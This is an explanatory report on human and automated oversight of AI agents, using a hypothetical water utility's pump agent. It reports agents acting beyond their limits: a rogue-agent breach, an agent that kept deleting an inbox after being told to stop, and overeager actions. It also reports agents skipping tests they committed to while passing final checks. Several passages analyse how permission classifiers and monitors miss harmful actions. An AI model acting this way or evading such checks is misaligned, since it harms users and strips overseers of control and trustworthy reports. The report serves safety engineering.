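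Searching old logs is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The company has since added monitoring so that staff can stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

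The portal also lacked a boundary, since it gave a stranger's software access that it should have refused. At the Australian inquiry, a member asked OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, whether one of its models could breach a water, gas or oil facility. Kwon replied that the company didn't know, because it would depend on the facility's own safeguards, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The water utility's gateway restricts only the utility's own agent. To keep out other people's agents, the pump controllers themselves have to reject any command that doesn't come from the gateway or the control room.

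## How well does human approval restrain an agent?

The water utility's gateway blocks actions that its rules forbid and requires an operator's approval for some others, such as starting a pump. Approval helps only if the operator would notice a bad request. Studies of Anthropic's Claude Code suggest that people often miss them, at least when there are dozens of requests to review.

### What each kind of oversight asks of a person

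*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight (confirming a step, previewing a plan, and interrupting or taking over) and recommends choosing among them based on the impact of the action.

When an agent needs approval before each action, it waits while a person judges that single request. Each judgement is small, but the person has to make many of them, and steps that look harmless one at a time can together cause harm, such as emptying a tank.

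A person who approves a plan judges the whole course of action once, before the agent acts. They have to imagine what could go wrong, and their approval does little to restrain the agent if it then departs from the plan.

A supervisor lets the agent act without waiting and steps in when necessary, as experienced Claude Code users tended to do in Anthropic's February 2026 usage study. The supervisor must pay attention while nothing is wrong, have enough time to prevent the damage, and have a stop control that works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's tool calls, since a message to the model may have no effect. The supervisor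 may also have little time to react, because an agent can delete a lot of email in a few seconds.

### Approving one command at a time

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The rate may be high because users are careless or because nearly all the actions are safe. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had avoided prompts by either bypassing permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

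To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

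The gap is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The testers may have been less careful than people working on real projects because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Some of those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The results also depend on the choice of commands, and Anthropic sells the product that performed best. The experiment can't show how well a trained operator would judge two requests a night about a familiar pump.

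People did much better in Yan's study, where 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking travel. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Unlike in most coding sessions, they had only 18 decisions to make, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been blocked.

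The wording of a prompt matters because people can't judge effects they can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

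### Watching for rare failures

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people who monitor machines. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports that people watching a display for rare targets respond more slowly and miss more of them than people who see targets often, and that the effect grows with time on the task. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because sustained attention wears people out or because boredom lets their minds wander. The paper gives the example of the 1999 Paddington rail disaster in Britain, where a slow response to a stop signal let a train run another 600 metres into the path of an oncoming one.

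People also search differently when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which searchers found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they were more willing to conclude that nothing was there and looked at fewer objects in each image. Even an experienced and motivated network security analyst can begin to miss threats in under 20 minutes, according to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*.

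Many laboratory tasks are duller than real work, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cautions that their findings may not fully carry over to an office. A control room operator has alarms and other duties that break up the monotony or compete for attention.

If the findings carry over, human reviewers will miss a larger share of harmful requests as agents improve. Suppose an agent's harmful requests fall from 10 to 1 per 1,000, and the operator, who now rarely sees one, misses 80% of them instead of 40%. The number that gets through falls from 4 to 0.8 per 1,000. That improvement comes from the agent, since the operator now stops only 0.2 harmful requests per 1,000, down from 6.

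### Approving a plan

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and normally edits nothing until the user approves a written plan. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes, or approve it and choose whether to review the individual edits too. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People probably read plans more closely, but the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since a user may reject a safe plan just to get a different design.

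Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, found that plan review can become a formality too. Of the ten software practitioners they interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria so reviewers can comment on each one. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan with Waypoint and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents then carried out all 32 plans unattended.

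Every result passed the tests for the requested feature. But the reviewers had also added commitments to the plans, such as extra tests or a particular way of storing data. The agents kept 31 of 33 such commitments in the Waypoint plans but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Most of the broken commitments in the ordinary plans concerned tests and other checks that the agents never carried out. The numbers are small, and Waypoint increased the time spent on review and revision from 8.2 to 18.0 minutes. Still, the results show that an agent can depart from an approved plan and pass every test of the finished product.

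*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an earlier experiment, found problems even with good plans. It had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the assistant's plans, and their edits improved one faulty plan but made the three perfect ones slightly worse. People also often trusted plans that looked plausible but contained errors. Of 717 tasks that began execution with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended with the wrong result, mostly because the agent chose an invalid action or entered a wrong value. Current agents make fewer such mistakes, but reviewing a plan can't catch errors the agent makes while carrying it out.

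Plan approval should work better for pumps than for code. An operator can approve a schedule of pump speeds for the night alongside a forecast of the tank level, and the gateway can then block any command that departs from the schedule. A coding plan such as "Reorganise the data layer" is not exact enough for a gateway to enforce in this way.

### The classifier that replaced the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, a separate language model, answers most permission prompts instead of the user. From 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Newer versions use auto mode by default for interactive sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Fixed rules decide routine actions first, and the classifier reviews most other actions before they run.

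Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool outputs, which could let a malicious web page influence it directly. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the identifier or invented it, because it doesn't see tool outputs.

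For each action, the classifier checks whether a block rule applies (for instance, against destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or disabling safeguards), whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised the action. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should block it from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

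The model first makes a quick yes-or-no check and is instructed to block when in doubt. If this check flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to answer prompts again. If no one is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The water agent's stopping rule is stricter and applies after two forbidden requests within an hour.

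In March, Anthropic reported that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff's agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, where an agent trying to help had gone dangerously beyond what the user asked. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, since the quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls.

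In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an overall miss rate of 81.0% in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Later work suggests that stating the permitted scope in each request reduces the misses. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code and two other products on similarly vague requests. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. Yang and colleagues then added the scope to each request, for example that the agent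 may delete only files belonging to one named person. When Claude Code's classifier judged the same actions again, it approved 8% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% of the permitted ones. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. A utility that writes a detailed specification for its agent therefore also makes any automated reviewer more accurate.

### Harmful actions per thousand

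These miss rates are easier to compare as numbers of actions. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 actions submitted for review are harmful. This 1% base rate is an assumption, with a rough basis in Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, who describe OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. In their illustration of its use inside the company, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewing model refused seven, or about 1%. Some refusals may have been mistakes, and the model may have missed other harmful actions. The number that gets through is:

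harmful actions approved = 1,000 × 0.01 × miss rate

| Arrangement | Miss rate | Harmful actions approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 10 |
| Paid testers | 86.4% | 8.6 |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 9.5 |
| Lay users approving all 18 actions of a simulated day | 40.4% | 4.0 |
| Classifier, on the commands the testers saw | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| Classifier, on 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 1.7 |
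| Classifier, on vague requests | 54% | 5.4 |
| Classifier, on the same requests with the scope stated | 8% | 0.8 |
| Classifier and paid testers, either able to block | 10.4% | 1.0 |

Only the paid testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the other rows can't be used to rank people against software. If the base rate were 0.1% and the miss rates stayed the same, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large, but people's miss rates would probably rise.

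The last row comes from Anthropic's counts of which commands the testers and the classifier each blocked. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Human approval of every command was therefore a poor backup to the classifier, since adding it would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

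### Fewer approvals, and who checks the rest

The usual argument for fewer approvals is that people have limited attention and should save it for the decisions that matter. Yan's study only partly supports this. In one group, a model screened the 18 actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than those who judged all 18. Removing eight safe prompts didn't make people more careful, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

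Letting people set rules beforehand did not solve the problem either. A third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach the assistant asked them about.

Automating the other decisions means one fallible model checks another. When both come from the same company, they may share blind spots. An attacker who finds a weakness in the checker can use it against every customer, whereas people's lapses vary. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's version offers no guarantee of security and would not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Willison (2026), a programmer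 who writes about AI, accepts that constant prompts don't work but wants more independent tests of the alternative. He would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

This is a good reason not to make a classifier the only barrier between an agent and a pump, but a much weaker reason to return to approving every command, since the people in Anthropic's experiment missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

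Some users already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when changing live infrastructure. This habit makes another of Anthropic's comparisons harder to interpret. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If people switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions would look worse even if the approvals reduced harm.

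At the water utility, the gateway can enforce the numerical limits and leave the operator to decide only when to start or stop a pump. If that produces two requests a night and one in a hundred is bad, the operator will see a bad one about every 50 nights. Two requests a night should be too few to cause fatigue, but bad ones would still be rare enough to miss. To measure how often operators miss them, the utility could borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally show the operator a fake request that would drain the tank, with the gateway set to discard it whatever the answer. If operators approve most of the fakes, the approval step provides little protection, even if it satisfies a legal duty of oversight, and the utility should tighten the limits in the gateway.

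## How can a whole system be shown to stay within its limits?

The water utility now has a specification, a gateway that enforces it and an operator who approves pump starts. Before it connects the agent to real pumps, it needs evidence that these parts together will keep the pressure and the tank level within their limits. That evidence has to cover what could happen on the utility's own network, including on nights that nobody tested. A benchmark score can't provide this, because it only measures how often an agent succeeded on someone else's tasks.

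In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide the case that a system stays within its limits into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A claim might be that the tank never falls below its fire reserve, and the evidence might be 500 simulated nights on which it didn't. The argument has to explain why those results should also hold next winter. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is the weak part when the system being tested is an agent. For example, established methods assume that repeated tests sample a stable process and that results stay valid until someone changes the system. An agent with a memory can break both assumptions even if its software stays the same.

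Agents also fail differently from hardware parts such as pump bearings. Those parts fail at random, so engineers can measure an average failure rate for each, but Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic. The same conditions trigger the same fault until someone changes the design. For example, the gateway, the pumps and the sensors all worked on the evening when permitted speed cuts drained the tank into its fire reserve, and the same cuts would drain it again if those conditions recurred.

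### Finding hazards when nothing has broken

Hazard analysis looks for such cases before anyone runs a test. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied a method called systems-theoretic process analysis to coding agents that AI developers use inside their own companies. The method treats an accident as a failure to control a process, whether or not a component broke. It has four steps:

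1. List the unacceptable losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a generic developer. In their model, an engineer assigns work to the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. A safety team receives monitoring reports and can shut the agent down. One unsafe command is a shutdown issued after the agent has done harm. This can happen even if the monitor flags the problem correctly and the shutdown works perfectly, because the report may sit in a queue or the company's decision procedure may take too long.

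Oversight can run far behind the agent, and in the Medicare breach it ran months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews a session after it ends. Under the model's assumptions, a person sees the flagged cases roughly 30 minutes later. If a session lasts two hours, a harmful command in the first minute reaches a person after about two and a half hours. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require oversight to be faster than the agent for any action that affects safety. Where it isn't, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up.

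The utility could analyse the gateway's command to return the pumps to the schedule in the same way.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example at the utility |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come when needed | Both level sensors stick at 70%, so the gateway sees no problem |
| It comes when it does harm | A fire starts while a pump is running faster than the schedule, and the return to the schedule slows it down |
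| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tank reaches 60% during the morning peak, when the schedule can't refill it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An operator lets the agent resume before the tank has recovered |

The stuck sensors are the only broken parts. The fire exposes a mistake in the utility's specification, which requires the pumps to return to the schedule when any operating condition fails. "No fire" is one of those conditions, so a fire returns the pumps to the schedule. The fallback should be able to raise pump speeds during a fire but not lower them.

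Carlucci and colleagues also used a method for finding ordinary changes that add up to a hazard. For example, a company may upgrade its model overnight while the monitor is still tuned to the old one. Over months, staff may grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything and review more code in the same time. Each of these decisions is reasonable but weakens control. The method assumes people and systems are doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

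Neither method gives probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards because they had no operational data. Different analysts would probably draw different control structures. A language model generated about 250 candidate causes, and another instance of it grouped them into about 30 types, so the list may have unnoticed gaps. Hazard analysis is good for finding things to fix and test, but a finished analysis doesn't show that the system is safe.

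### What coverage means

Scenario tests check how the system behaves in the situations found in the hazard analysis, and in many others. Testers of ordinary software usually sort inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour, then try one from each class. Richard and colleagues show how this can fail with an agent that reassigns military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force is committed. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one per class might try only the harmless one.

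One proposal borrows from automated driving. The developer declares the system's operating conditions (its operational design domain), samples scenarios from them, and claims coverage of those conditions only. "Full coverage" then means that testers tried every listed combination of conditions, not that they tried everything that could happen or that the system passed.

Suppose the utility describes a night by six conditions: tank level, demand, starting hour, available pumps, sensor faults and the operator's response. If each has three possible values, there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 combinations. Testers often run only enough tests to cover every pair of values from different conditions. There are 135 such pairs and each test covers 15, so about a dozen well-chosen tests are enough. This approach assumes that failures come from only a few conditions at once, and Richard and colleagues note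 that nobody has confirmed this for agents. In the example of the draining tank, the failure required a low level at ten in the evening, cuts to both pumps and a heavy morning demand, so a dozen tests could easily miss it.

A simulator could run all 729 combinations, and it should run each several times because an agent may act differently on identical inputs. Even then, a value such as "60% to 75% full" does not distinguish a tank at 61% from one at 74%.

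Sifakis is more pessimistic, arguing that AI systems have no coverage measure under which more tests reliably bring more confidence. For example, car makers cite the number of simulated miles without showing which situations those miles included. Concentrating on the hardest cases doesn't solve this, because a system that passes them can still fail easier ones. I think he is right about the limits of what coverage can prove, but a declared list at least lets an outsider see what the testers left out.

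The approach used for roads is also difficult to apply to battlefields, because an enemy chooses many of the conditions. A water network is more like a road, since no adversary shapes its conditions unless someone plants malicious instructions in a work order.

Testers also need to judge the whole run, because the tank may be full at six in the morning even though the pressure fell below 20 psi at three. Some developers use a language model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's reasoning, with its actions unchanged, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Sifakis's distinction between technical and non-technical systems applies here, since software can compare a pressure reading with a limit, but someone has to interpret a paragraph of text. The utility should score each run on the simulated pressures and tank levels and ignore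 the agent's account of what it did.

Test results can also become outdated without anyone noticing. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a naval agent passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which the new officer can't tell apart from observations. The agent's memory has changed its behaviour, but the software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the tested system, feed it some of the live inputs and check whether it still behaves like the live system. The utility could also clear the agent's memory every night, if the agent works well enough without it.

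When a second agent is added to a system, the two should be tested together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43% of the time.

### A guarantee in three layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose to build a guarantee for the whole system out of guarantees for its parts. Their design has three layers, which check different things at different times:

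- The *user layer* checks the plan against the user's instructions and the rules before the system looks at the world.
- The *operational layer* checks whether current conditions are within the operational design domain.
- The *functional layer* monitors and corrects the action while it is happening.

Each layer has a contract under which it meets a guarantee with a stated probability, provided that its assumption holds. That guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In a care robot, for example, the user layer guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms. The operational layer assumes this and guarantees that the robot stays within its permitted conditions and speed. The functional layer assumes that the robot stays within those limits and guarantees that it doesn't hit anyone.

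If *p*<sub>U</sub>, *p*<sub>O</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> are the probabilities that the three guarantees hold, the probability that all of them hold satisfies:

P(safe) ≥ *p*<sub>U</sub> + *p*<sub>O</sub> + *p*<sub>F</sub> − 2

For the robot, Bensalem and colleagues assume probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the layers fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. In the worst case, no two layers ever fail on the same occasion, and at least one fails 23% of the time. The bound is therefore 0.77.

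This bound holds however the failures depend on one another. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a slightly better result, 0.787, but that figure is valid only if the failures are independent. Dependence matters far more when the layers are meant to back each other up, so that harm occurs only if all three fail.

| Event | If failures are independent | If they may depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
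| All three guarantees hold | 78.7% | 77% to 90% |
| All three fail together | 0.04% | 0% to 5% |

The probability of a joint failure could therefore be 125 times the figure obtained by multiplication. This could happen if the same language model worked in every layer, since one malicious instruction might mislead every layer. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a separate model of the physics. They also suggest using different language models for different layers, but these would still share much of their training data.

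Their numbers only illustrate the method. Two formulas that should both give the exact probability for the same robot give 0.826 and 0.857, so the inputs are inconsistent. A third formula, which they call a lower bound, gives 0.830 but is an upper bound. The simple bound above is sound, though a utility with layers this weak could have a failure on 84 nights a year. Strengthening some layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer falls to 0.75, the bound is only 0.73 even with the other two at 0.99.

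Nobody yet has a good way to estimate the probabilities for a real agent. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply, and everything has to be measured again when the model changes.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that at least three layers are needed, because the plan, the state of the world and the movement become known at different times. This claim is true almost by definition, because they count a single program that checks all three in turn as three hidden layers. Their better argument is that separate layers are easier to audit.

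### Certificates for a maximum level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent's maximum level of autonomy, which is narrower than certifying its safety. The developer writes an *autonomy case*, which sets out evidence that the agent acts at or below that level. Feng and colleagues modelled it on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

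The developer gives the autonomy case and a working copy of the agent to an independent body. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. It runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate, which is stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. If the agent fails, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

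A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of these can void it. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can edit a database, which creates new situations where the agent might need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also void its certificate. The developer then has to apply again, though the certifying body could handle minor updates faster.

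These rules miss the changes in memory that Richard and colleagues describe, which can shift the agent's behaviour while its model, tools and environment stay the same. The rules can also be too strict when models are updated often, because a utility that uses a model through an online service could lose its certificate whenever the provider changed the model.

"No more than level 4" is also a claim about everything the agent might do, so tests can disprove it but can't prove it. If the water agent asks permission before starting a pump in all 100 tests, it could still start one without asking up to 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. Assisted evaluation doesn't address this, because it measures how much help the agent needs. The gateway's settings are better evidence. If the gateway rejects every pump start that an operator hasn't approved, the limit holds for any model, as long as the agent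 has no other way to start the pumps.

A certificate of this kind could support a safety case by showing that a person will be consulted, but it wouldn't establish that the agent is safe. Someone would also have to show that the person notices bad requests.

### Three hundred million hours

According to Sifakis, safety-critical systems should fail no more than about 10<sup>−8</sup> times per hour, or once in 100 million hours. Testing alone can't realistically show that an agent meets this limit.

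If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. To support a rate of at most λ with 95% confidence, testers need a clean record so long that a system with that rate would achieve it only 5% of the time:

e<sup>−λ*T*</sup> = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For λ = 10<sup>−8</sup>, *T* is about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours.

| Failure rate to support | Hours without a failure | Time for one system |
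|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup> per hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the last requirement to about 470 million hours.

The same calculation applies to tests of language models, with prompts instead of hours. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to 0.57%. The largest of the eight test suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and if none of them produced a harmful answer, the true rate could still be up to 0.14%.

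Simulation could supply the 300 million hours in under two weeks if ten thousand copies of the utility's system each ran at 100 times real speed. But the result would apply only to the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a way that old valves stick, none of those hours would test for it. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calculates similar bounds for how well agents choose tools, and accordingly ties each bound to a declared distribution of test cases.

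The formula also assumes independent tests. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a clean record may only mean that the tests were too similar or that the testers' software didn't detect failures. If testers can't rule this out, further clean runs may stop adding confidence. A few early failures can help, because they show that the tests don't all have the same result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies bounds on whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, warns that audits don't test their underlying assumptions, and that the bounds can change substantially when those assumptions do.

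Aviation partly avoids the problem by building confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already flown more than 62 million times. The evidence at certification only has to cover a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they help justify the next six with more aircraft. The utility could likewise start with one pump on mild nights. But its record would grow slowly, and a new model would put much of that record in doubt.

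### Taking the model out of the argument

A better approach is to design the system so that its safety depends less on the agent. Nuclear engineers do this with protection systems, which shut a reactor down when something else goes wrong. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station. If tests are independent, about 46,000 tests without a failure would support that target with 99% confidence, which is a lot of testing but possible.

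At the utility, harm from a dangerous command requires the agent to send one and the gateway to let it through:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous commands × probability that the gateway passes one

If the agent sends a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the gateway passes one in 100,000, the result is 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. Supporting the first figure with 95% confidence takes 3,000 hours without a dangerous command. Supporting the second takes 300,000 test commands, which would need only 16 minutes at the 3.2 milliseconds per check of Microsoft's gateway. (Confidence in the two figures together is at least 90%, so the utility would test somewhat more to reach 95%.)

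This calculation is unreliable because the gateway's failures are systematic. The original rules would always have allowed the cuts that drained the tank, rather than once in 100,000 times. Random test commands measure how well the gateway enforces its rules, not whether the rules are sufficient.

The utility can avoid estimating the agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent always sends the most harmful commands the gateway allows. After the draining-tank incident, the utility added a rule that takes control from the agent once the tank is 10 percentage points below the level the schedule would have produced. The pumps then follow the schedule, so the tank stays about 10 points below the scheduled level. If the scheduled level never drops below 62%, the tank never drops below about 52%, just above the 50% fire reserve.

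This argument doesn't depend on the model, so it would still hold if the model were replaced. A different model could save more or less electricity, but it couldn't push the tank into the reserve with the commands that the gateway lets it send on its own. This is a much stronger result than a clean test record.

It also shows where the margin is too thin. The specification lets the two level sensors differ by up to 3 points. If the gateway uses the higher reading and the lower one is right, the tank could fall to 49%. Using the lower reading fixes this unless both sensors are wrong in the same direction.

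The argument still assumes that the pumps follow the schedule, that demand does not push the scheduled level itself below 62%, and that the agent has no way around the gateway. The last assumption is hard to show by random testing, because an attacker would look for the one weakness that the tests missed. Utilities also have less experience with software that might search for a way out than with pumps and demand.

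The argument also covers only the tank level. The utility needs a separate argument for pressure, and it may not have thought of every harm. For example, frequent speed changes could stir up sediment and turn the water brown, and the specification has no rule about that. The argument doesn't cover starting and stopping pumps either, where an operator can approve a request that drains the tank. For those actions, the utility would have to either show that operators catch bad requests or have the gateway reject any request that would take the tank below its limit, even if an operator had approved it.

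## How much autonomy do agents have in power, water and other infrastructure?

Few real agents in infrastructure have as much autonomy as the water agent in the earlier examples, which is allowed to change pump speeds without asking anyone. Most published systems advise an engineer or draft something for one to review, and those that act alone mostly do so in a simulator.

How much we can learn from a system's results also depends on the stage it has reached. A deployed system is in routine use, while a pilot runs in a real facility for a limited time. In a simulation, the agent controls only a software copy of the equipment. A proposal has been described but not built.

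### Systems in routine use

Operators publish little about the agents they have deployed. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* says that infrastructure operators in the United States use AI for analytics dashboards, real-time load management and, recently, multi-agent tools that support decisions. By that description, the agents advise the operators. The dashboards and load management might not use a language model, so a statement that "AI" helps run a grid is weak evidence that agents do.

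Two companies described earlier give their agents slightly more freedom. Microsoft's agents can request prepared repairs for network faults, and ExxonMobil's can repair drilling data under supervision.

### Power grids

Al-Refai and colleagues describe how research on power systems moved from models that only predict or classify to assistants that answer engineers' questions, and then to agents that plan and use tools. Systems of all three kinds still exist. GAIA, a language model trained for grid dispatch, leaves every decision to human dispatchers. PowerChain drafts analyses of local distribution grids, and its developers tested it on a real utility's data. DrAgent analyzes records of electrical disturbances and shows the engineer its steps.

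Grid-Agent (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few infrastructure agents that act, though only on a simulated network. Its task is to clear violations, meaning voltages outside their permitted range, lines carrying more than their rating, and parts of the network cut off from supply. It can open and close switches, use batteries, or cut some customers' demand, and is instructed to try these in that order. A planning agent writes a list of actions, and other software applies them to a copy of the network and recalculates the power flows. If the result is no better, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and plans again.

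The test networks were the IEEE 30-bus and 69-bus systems and a small European one from the engineering association CIGRE. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The hardest case began with 29 violations. Four of the six language models tested cleared every violation in every scenario. The two smallest succeeded in 63% and 44% of scenarios. The fastest model took just under six seconds on average, and the two largest took more than 16 seconds.

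The 100% success rate is impressive, but the networks are tiny, and Zhang and colleagues compared the language models only with one another. They leave a comparison with conventional optimisation software for future work, so we don't know whether the agent's solutions were good or merely allowed. The agent can also choose where to place a battery, which is unrealistic as an emergency measure because a utility can't install one at a new site in six seconds.

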